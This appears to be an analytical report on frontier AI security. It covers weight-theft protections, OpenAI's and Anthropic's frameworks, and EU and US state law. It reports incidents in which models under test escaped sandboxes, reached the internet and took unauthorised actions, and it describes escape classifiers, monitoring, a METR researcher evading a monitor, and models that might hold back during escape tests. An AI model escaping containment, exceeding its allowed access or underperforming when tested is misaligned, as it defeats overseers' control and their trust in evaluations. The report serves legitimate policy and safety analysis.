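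- **Monitoring.** The sixteen practices include continuous monitoring with staff on call, which is a general security measure. OpenAI said in August that its monitoring of model behaviour had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

It is hard to show that OpenAI broke its framework, because the relevant requirements were too general. For example, a company could meet the requirement to isolate workloads with a sandbox that any strong model could escape. The framework also didn't clearly require the pause that followed. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the later slowdown of Astra as required by the framework, because the model might have reached Critical. OpenAI's rules responded to a model's capabilities and had no trigger based on its past actions.

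On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that a misconfigured test environment, run by an outside company, had left the models with internet access. As at OpenAI, the models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in safety reports before the tests.

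Version 3 of Anthropic's policy had no fixed containment standard for the company to break. The older ASL-3 standard would probably not have helped either. That standard required Anthropic to document its security in third-party environments, but the purpose was to protect the weights. A testing company can run a model through Anthropic's service without holding the weights, so it could have met every requirement about theft and still connected the model to the internet by mistake.

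In another case the following month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take a series of unauthorised actions. Stronger barriers would not have prevented the harm, because the access was part of the test. Only better behaviour by the model, or somebody watching closely enough to stop it, could have done so.

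Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reported in November that Google and Meta had also disclosed cases since July in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, so far without significant consequences. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that one testing firm, the Israeli start-up Irregular, was involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

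Frameworks helped create the situation in which these incidents happened. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer removes its safeguards, gives it tools and has it attempt attacks. During the test, the model may be more dangerous than it will ever be as a product. That is a reason to set the containment standard before the test instead of waiting for the result. The testing is still needed, because without it nobody would know how well to guard the model.

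### How Anthropic tightened its tests

Anthropic paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its internal tests too. When it resumed, it had added a new classifier, a program that checks whether a model is trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to the company's explanation quoted by CNA. This is more useful than a log reviewed the next day, although Anthropic gave no figures on how often the classifier misses an attempt or stops harmless work.

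According to ITPro, Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber tests into stronger sandboxes and had unreleased models try to break out of them. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. It also reduced the number of human and automated accounts that can reach the weights, which helps against both a thief and a model. The company reassigned about 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

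New rules also apply to outside testers, who must run tests in hardened sandboxes without internet access, monitor them continuously, and have the model look for flaws in the set-up under close supervision before the real test begins. They must also check whether a task is impossible. This last rule follows from Anthropic's diagnosis, since a model that single-mindedly pursues a narrow task could be more likely to leave the test environment if it can't finish the task inside.

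### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

OpenAI's first changes, in August, were stronger isolation and wider monitoring. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergo reinforcement learning or testing with tools. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A fast agent can do a lot in that time, and OpenAI also allowed up to 30 minutes for the alert to be sent after the monitoring first detected a problem.

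Despite these controls, a model in training reached the internet on 20 September. During the 11-day halt that followed, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a full safety case for the run.

The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents caused by misaligned models. The technical safeguards fall into three groups:

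1. **Alignment training.** Developers avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks. They also track whether it recognises tests, and set limits that would block a run.

2. **Containment.** Developers attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, after first analysing whether that is safe. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that they should also test every service the model might touch during training.

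3. **Monitoring.** Developers keep records that nobody can alter and watch the model live. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the proposal would also have several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case and let any one of them veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The proposal is stricter than the Preparedness Framework, which leaves the final decision to the chief executive. But all the reviewers would work for OpenAI, and the chief executive could presumably replace them.

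The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so Heron's developer could follow them fully and then let its own staff use the finished model, and give the model access to their code and messages, without writing a second safety case.

OpenAI's November post also covered the later stages. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. During training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring, and keeps the model off the live internet. Once employees start using the model, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls. It monitors all internal uses that involve tools. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

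IT之家 highlighted another measure from the same post, a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the systems that run its models, so it works even if a research team hasn't added its own off switch. A person or program still has to detect the problem and give the order.

OpenAI has also asked outsiders to check some of this. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against it and whether the safeguards would detect them.

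### Which changes are in a framework?

Almost none of the new controls seem to have entered one.

| Change | Where the company published it | Place in a framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Post, August | None yet, though OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI's safety cases before training | Post, September | None yet, though OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify them |
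| OpenAI's training without live internet, and reviews between stages | Post, November | None yet |
| Anthropic's classifier, blocked traffic and rules for testers | Post, August | None known |
| Anthropic's analysis of misalignment in internal use | Risk Report, August | The policy requires the report, but no level of containment |
| Anthropic's plan to monitor people and AI systems for worrying behaviour | Roadmap, due January 2027 | A public goal, not a commitment |

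The documents changed little. The policy changes listed in Anthropic's August report concern capability thresholds, dates, redactions and governance, and none of the headings mentions containment. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' policy pages, found only formatting changes when OpenAI updated its Governance Framework page in September.

If a practice is described only in a blog post, the company can drop it without notice, and outsiders may never find out. OpenAI could let its models use the live internet in training again without amending any framework. In September it promised to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, but it decides for itself which safeguards are sufficient.

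There is a fair case for starting with blog posts, because OpenAI had to revise its defences in August, September and November, and a framework that listed every setting would have been out of date each time. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says more broadly that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development. AISI wants to work out best practice with developers first, which could later inform formal standards, and doesn't intend to impose requirements.

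Instead of listing settings, a framework could name the attacker that its security measures must stop, as the better standards against theft already do. For example, a developer could promise not to run a model with tools and reduced refusals until a model at least as capable, with the same tools, had tried to escape from the same environment and failed. OpenAI and Anthropic already run tests of roughly this kind, so the promise would require fairly little extra work, and it would get stricter as their models improved.

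Such a test has two weaknesses. A new model's first escape attempt is risky, so people would have to supervise it closely and begin with partly trained versions. A failed escape is also weaker evidence of good security than a failed burglary, because a model that recognises the test might hold back, so the developer would still need to monitor the model after it passed.

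## What does the law require?

The law now requires some of what developers once promised voluntarily. The European Union requires adequate security for the most advanced models and can fine a company that doesn't provide it. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of their unreleased weights. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect in January 2027. None of these laws sets a minimum comparable to SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale, so developers still largely choose how strong their security should be.

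### The European duty and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A recital mentions theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing algorithms as well as weights. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but create no duties of their own.

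The word "adequate" is vague, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code can show they comply with the Act by following it, while other companies have to show compliance another way.

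The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers theft. Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors", given what the signatory's models can do now and are likely to be able to do later.

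The Code doesn't explicitly require protection against states. The developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, might reasonably exclude states from its expected attackers if Heron's only dangerous ability were helping novices make known pathogens. Excluding them would be hard to justify if Heron could automate AI research. But the developer makes the initial judgement, and the Code doesn't specify how likely the defence must be to succeed.

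The Code also has no exemption for insiders who already have access to the weights. Anthropic, whose ASL-3 standard did not cover the threat from those employees, has signed the Code. It is unclear whether a signatory could define its Security Goal just as narrowly, but it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.

Some recent changes to the frameworks seem to result from the Code. xAI now promises a documented "Security Goal", which is the Code's exact term. Google's Level 2+ added protection against insiders and non-state outsiders, and its examples include sandboxes and checks for tampered training data. All of these appear in the Code. OpenAI has also signed the Code, so it should have told the AI Office which attackers it means to stop, even though it doesn't name them in its public frameworks.

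### What are the listed measures?

| Part of the list | Examples |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor login, email filtering, rules for removable media, regular updates |
| Protecting unreleased weights | A register of every device that stores them, alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device, 256-bit encryption, confidential computing "as appropriate" |
| Access through software | Approval for each person and program, checked at least every six months, and limits on the rate of output |
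| Insiders, including models | Background checks, training for staff, sandboxes, checks for tampered training data |
| Assurance | Outside security reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, tests of employees' integrity |

This list is more specific about weights than OpenAI's sixteen practices, and it treats a model that copies itself out as an insider threat. But it sets no figure for the output limit. Heron's developer could set the limit at a gigabyte or a terabyte a month per account, though only the gigabyte limit would do much to slow a thief.

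Under the Code, as with RAND's benchmarks, a company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify each substitute in a report to the AI Office. The report must also explain how the company's security measures meet its security goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions, and the public receives at most a summary.

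The Code exempts a model from these security requirements if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is narrower than Google's comparison with other developers, because a rival's poorly guarded model doesn't count. But the Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. If Heron were worse than an open model at most tasks but better at biology, its developer might claim an exemption it shouldn't get. The AI Office could reject the claim, since the Code says to interpret its rules in light of their purpose.

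Signatories also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, including the risk of theft. This resembles the fixed obligation to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Each signatory still writes its own test for acceptable risk, but must justify its conclusion to a regulator.

If someone steals the weights, the company has five days to send the AI Office an initial report. The rule mentions "(self-)exfiltration", and the brackets suggest that it covers thefts by people as well as escapes by models. But the wording is awkward, because the rule refers to incidents that the model's "involvement" led to, and theft by a person doesn't easily fit that description.

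### Who signed, and what has the Commission asked?

The Commission's list of signatories in September 2026 included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Shah, 2025, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot weren't on the list either.

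Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, which has no exception like Meta's for security that isn't "commercially practicable". But Meta could argue that security it can't afford goes beyond what is "adequate".

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

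Some of these requests were about theft. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She didn't name the companies. A company that ignores a request can get a second one and then a fine.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models escaped from tests. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The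 Commission was still analysing the answers to its first requests.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models on the European market, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. The Code also covers a model's development, but a company can't extend the Commission's legal powers by signing a voluntary code. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have fined anyone under these rules.

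### California makes developers keep their own promises

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that includes how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. Weights presumably count as unreleased if the developer keeps them private, even when customers can use the model.

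The law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The law doesn't list any controls or classes of attacker, and it doesn't require the framework to cover algorithmic secrets.

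A million dollars is a small sum for a company of this size, though a public lawsuit could hurt it more in other ways. The bigger weakness is that the law gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose Heron's developer writes that two people approve every use of the weights. If an engineer skips the second approval during an emergency, the company may have broken the law. If it had promised only "appropriate access controls", a regulator would have trouble proving a violation. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

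California's reporting rule for theft is much weaker than Europe's. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) treats unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or theft, as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) also notes. The developer then normally has 15 days to report it. This rule wouldn't require the developer to tell the state if an intelligence service copied Heron and quietly used it for research. By the time someone was hurt, it would probably be too late to limit the spread of the weights.

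The legislature may have wanted to avoid too many reports about minor break-ins. It could have done that by requiring reports only when someone takes a complete copy of the weights, or enough of them to be useful.

### What do New York and Illinois add?

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely follow the template and definitions of California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York requires faster reports, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, and creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. As first passed in 2025, the RAISE Act would also have covered thefts that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The amended version follows California's definitions closely, so it probably covers a theft only if someone has been hurt.

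Illinois added the first US requirement for an independent audit. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor must receive all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied". According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also covers the publication of audit results.

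| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Security of weights | Adequate protection, with attackers and measures set out in the Code | The developer describes its own practices | Close to California's | The developer describes its own practices |
| When theft must be reported | Within five days, under the Code | Only after death or injury | Probably only after death or injury | Probably only after death or injury |
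| Independent audit | Outside security reviews "as appropriate", under the Code | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois requires a developer's framework to cover the security of unreleased weights and how the developer makes sure it implements the framework, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit checks whether a developer follows its framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. But a developer may write more carefully if it knows that an outsider will check its systems against the framework.

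Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every major developer. A handful of models exceeded the 10^26 threshold in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Is there a federal law?

Congress had not passed a comparable law by the summer of 2026. According to DLA Piper (2026), two legislators, one from each party, had released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" that would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. It does not seem to have become law since. A separate executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models.

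A federal law could replace parts of the state rules, and Illinois already has a process for this. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a state agency can designate federal requirements that are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that meets them would also satisfy the matching parts of the Illinois law.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Press reports, including one by the Associated Press, say it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no regulator or court can enforce it. If an auditor found that a company's weights were poorly protected, nobody could use the accord to make the company fix the problem. If the companies keep their word,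 the accord's audits could still begin before those in Illinois.

### Which of Anthropic's promises are enforceable?

Anthropic and OpenAI now each publish a document for regulators that is separate from their voluntary framework. Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It covers how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said at the time that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and could go beyond what the law requires.

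| Anthropic's promise | Where it appears | Can a regulator enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| To follow its stated practices for protecting weights | Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes, under SB 53 |
| To define a Security Goal and meet it | Code of Practice | Indirectly, through the AI Act's duty of adequate security |
| To keep protections at least as rigorous as in February 2026 | Roadmap | Not directly |
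| To complete most of its hardening programme by July 2027 | Roadmap | No, it is a public goal |
| To address gaps in its security in regular Risk Reports | Responsible Scaling Policy | Not directly, although SB 53 requires other reports |
| To delay training its next model until January | Chief executive's essay | No |

The voluntary documents still have some legal weight, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic claimed in a Risk Report that two people approve all access to its weights, knowing this was untrue, California could probably act. Missing the July 2027 target would be different, because Anthropic never claimed to be certain of meeting it.

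The boundary between the documents is also less clear than their titles suggest. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that definition, so a regulator could argue that Anthropic must follow both documents. No court seems to have considered this, and Anthropic would presumably reply that it had said which document was for compliance.

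A company could avoid the problem by writing one document for both purposes. METR (2025) drafted a template that matches each part of a framework to the Code's requirements. But lawyers would then have a reason to remove any goal the company might miss. Anthropic might never have published its plans for isolated research environments if missing a date could have led to a fine.

When a company has two documents, its more ambitious promises end up in the one that is easier to break. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its fixed obligation to pause. Even if that obligation had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a new version with its reasons. The European duty is harder to escape because the AI Act requires adequate security regardless of a company's own framework, and a company can't amend the Act.

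## Can an outsider tell whether a developer meets its own standard?

Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer keeps its published promises, because most of the evidence is inside the company. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, tried to work out from public facts whether Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Two people at Anthropic answered him, and the argument soon centered on what the word "insider" means.

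### Are the weights safe from the cloud provider?

Model weights are at most as safe as the computers that hold them, and Anthropic runs its models on computers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka's argument had three steps:

1. The standard covers corporate espionage teams. Version 2.2 of the policy made no exception for teams at Anthropic's own cloud providers. Habryka thought the providers didn't belong among the ten or so exempted non-state groups either, because they wouldn't need new zero-day attacks, and a list of every company with their level of skill would run well past ten.

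2. The providers have the weights. Customers can use Claude in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer the model too. Copies must therefore sit in a large number of fairly ordinary data centres.

3. Someone with physical access to a machine can probably take the weights from it. If a senior executive ordered the theft, the provider's team could alter access logs or redirect a new copy of Claude to a machine of its choice, then read the weights from memory. Anthropic had published a paper on making this much harder, but most of the measures in it weren't standard practice in data centres.

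Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach of its policy, though he didn't think it was being especially reckless. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three providers had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that Anthropic wasn't doing what it had promised in its policy.

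The third step is the weakest, because Habryka had to use industry norms and the timing of Anthropic's paper to infer how the machines were protected.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment in which it deploys its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with a senior executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the policy update of 14 May, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Clinton's first reply sounds like a claim that the defences would stop such an attack, but his second implies that Anthropic never promised they would.

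Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also said that the scenario was out of scope. He read "insider" broadly, citing the US cybersecurity agency CISA's definition, which includes contractors and others with authorised access to an organisation's systems. He considered this a natural category because such people are hard to defend against wherever they work, and the company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted. He also doubted that the providers had teams whose job was to steal from partners. For models at this level, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he didn't think theft by a provider would add much to that risk.

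Habryka objected that on this reading Anthropic could hand unencrypted weights to a competitor's chief executive without breaking its policy. He also estimated that Karnofsky's version of the exemption covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he had asked had pictured 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders.

Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. But version 2.2 of the policy exempts insiders with access to "systems that process model weights", a much larger group than those allowed to handle the weights. Karnofsky later said he had been thinking of the smaller group and, even after asking around, didn't know why the policy was worded more broadly.

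If the exemption covers only people authorised to handle the weights, it doesn't cover most data-centre technicians or executives at Google, so Anthropic complies only if its defences would stop them. Karnofsky guessed that someone who could merely log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but said he wasn't confident.

Habryka seems to have the better case on the wording. Version 2.2 refers to "internal employees" and covers partners' systems under a separate criterion. Someone in the discussion also searched RAND's report on model weights and found that it almost always uses "insider" to mean a company's own staff.

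### What would settle the dispute?

Anthropic could settle the question of wording by stating in one sentence whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy. But in an appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still listed corporate espionage among the threats it meant to stop, and still exempted insiders with access to systems that process the weights. It defined "sophisticated insiders" in almost the same words as before and did not say who counts as an insider.

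The factual question is harder. An outsider would need to know:

- whether the weights stay encrypted while a provider's machine is running the model, and who controls the keys;
- which of the provider's staff can log in to those machines or physically reach them, and whether they could alter the records;
- what happened when testers with the same access tried to take the weights.

Anthropic and its providers hold this evidence. Some of it is presumably written down, because version 2.2 required Anthropic to document how its models met the standard on partners' systems. A test result would be the most convincing evidence, since a sound design can fail when someone configures it badly.

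### Seven kinds of evidence

The table lists the evidence that an outsider might see, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Who checked? | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Company's statement | The company | It may be mistaken or leave things out |
| System card or Risk Report | The company, in more detail | The company decides what to redact |
| Certificate or attestation | An accredited auditor | The audit may not cover the systems that hold the weights |
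| Summary of a penetration test | Testers the company hired | The company chooses the target and writes the summary |
| Outside review | Independent experts reading the company's evidence | They depend on what the company gives them |
| Known breach | An intruder | It shows little about systems the intruder didn't try |
| Embedded evaluator | Independent experts with access like an employee's | The company may limit what they examine or publish |

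The order is only rough. A single breach can disprove a claim that a dozen certificates support.

### What a company says about itself

In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. A follow-up letter from the office of US congressman Greg Casar listed questions that Anthropic hadn't fully answered, including which period, models and types of test the runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents. Without those answers, an outsider can't tell what share of its tests Anthropic searched.

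Companies also revise their statements. According to thezvi, the critic Nathan Calvin pointed to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this explanation, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

A company can also be sincerely wrong about its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for all traffic from the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to a security blog's reading of the August Risk Report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. The fault concerned misuse, not theft,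 and a later search of Anthropic's retained transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse. But if an outsider had asked during those eleven months whether the filters covered contractors, Anthropic could have said yes and believed it.

In late October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document that a company gives US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over materially false or misleading statements in an S-1, so it is better evidence than a blog post. However, these filings mostly list what could go wrong. A warning that someone might steal the weights would protect Anthropic from lawsuits without showing how likely a theft was. thezvi was more interested in how the company's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric, and the same comparison would be useful for security.

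### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's 186-page August Risk Report, which covers February to July 2026, gives outsiders some information they couldn't otherwise get. For example, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos and no plan to release it. Without that disclosure, outsiders wouldn't know there was another set of weights to guard.

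The report's appendix on weight security is frank about what the company doesn't claim. ASL-3 still excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks, and Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop them. It expects the problem to get harder for three reasons:

- It is adding computing power from several providers whose security is not equally mature.
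- AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing.
- Tighter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make theft relatively more attractive to anyone who wants a model without safeguards.

Anthropic then lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval, and a rule that staff with privileged cloud access must log in again every hour. It redacted caveats on six of them and didn't identify which six. Those caveats could matter a great deal. Two-person approval, for example, would still be fairly strong if it just didn't yet apply to one small research cluster, but much weaker if emergency staff could skip it whenever they liked.

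The February report had a similar list of ten controls, with one marked redaction, in the entry on two-person approval. The increase from one redaction to six might mean that Anthropic found more weaknesses, or that it recorded them more thoroughly. In February, Anthropic also said that its ASL-3 safeguards "aim to be" highly protective and that its security programme "attempts to implement" layered defence. Those are statements of intent, and the only figure given for any of the ten controls was the hourly login.

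The incidents in the August report are more informative than the list of controls. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key for Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which was restricted at the time. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. An outsider can see from this how quickly the company can react and how long it can take to notice a problem.

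In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi found the August report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst. The possibility of such omissions is the main problem with evidence that a company selects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also had a Claude model review its assessment of Claude models and published the criticisms. One was that the company had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

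### Certificates and penetration tests

In February, Anthropic wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its security with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI systems), and had extended them to cover risks to model weights. A certificate for a general standard doesn't show that anyone independent has checked the extension, which matters most for theft. Anthropic also didn't say in the appendix which systems the auditors had examined.

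A penetration test is more relevant, because hired experts try to get in. No major developer seems to have published even a summary of a test in which people tried to steal its weights. Anthropic has, however, published an early test of a related defence, an AI system that watches for harmful actions by the agents its employees use. In February it reported that this monitor had caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks designed to be subtle, and 98% and 100% of those in two smaller sets.

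Those figures are a good model for what a company could publish about theft, since they include both the number of attacks and the number that got through. But they depend heavily on how inventive the attackers were. Over roughly the same period, a researcher from METR got past Anthropic's monitoring with modest effort, as described below.

### Outside review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim in its February report, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's reviewers had seen material that the public hasn't, so an outsider learns more from their verdict than from reading the section alone.

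The review also led to changes. METR (2026) published two versions in May, the second of which accounted for revisions Anthropic was expected to make to its report. METR promised to publish another update if the final text materially changed its opinion. It also explained how it did the review, so readers can see where it relied on the company's word.

According to thezvi, METR later reviewed a report, apparently the August one, and questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer can reasonably accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, but readers can easily miss that difference when a company reports that outside experts agreed.

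The February review covered automated research, not the appendix on weight security. A company could truthfully say that independent experts had reviewed its Risk Report even if none of them had examined whether someone could steal the model.

### How testers reached Anthropic's Slack

On 26 October 2026, The Washington Post reported that a start-up called Cathedral had got into Anthropic's internal systems, including employees' Slack messages. The newspaper had seen Cathedral's own report. Cathedral had been testing Anthropic's defences through a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws.

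According to Inc. Russia, Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. They then turned to the third-party programs that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. AI agents got in through these in under 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, and Slack messages about the company's most advanced models.

TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reported that Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but not source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

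Both sides have an interest in how people see the incident. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, so a frightening report helps advertise its services. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and it accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and failing to disclose everything it had done. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reported that Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, examined the findings at the newspaper's request and thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

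The break-in doesn't show that Anthropic failed to meet ASL-3, which concerns the theft of weights. Nobody has reported that Cathedral tried to reach the weights, so the evidence doesn't support Infobae's suggestion that the stronger defences around the models held in this and two other recent incidents. If Cathedral hasn't disclosed all its activity, as Anthropic claims, then Anthropic's statement that Cathedral didn't reach the weights rests on the company's own records.

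The systems that Cathedral reached could still help a thief. Messages about advanced models may contain algorithmic secrets, which ASL-3 doesn't cover. Salaries and transcripts could help someone work out which engineers handle the weights and which of them might accept a bribe.

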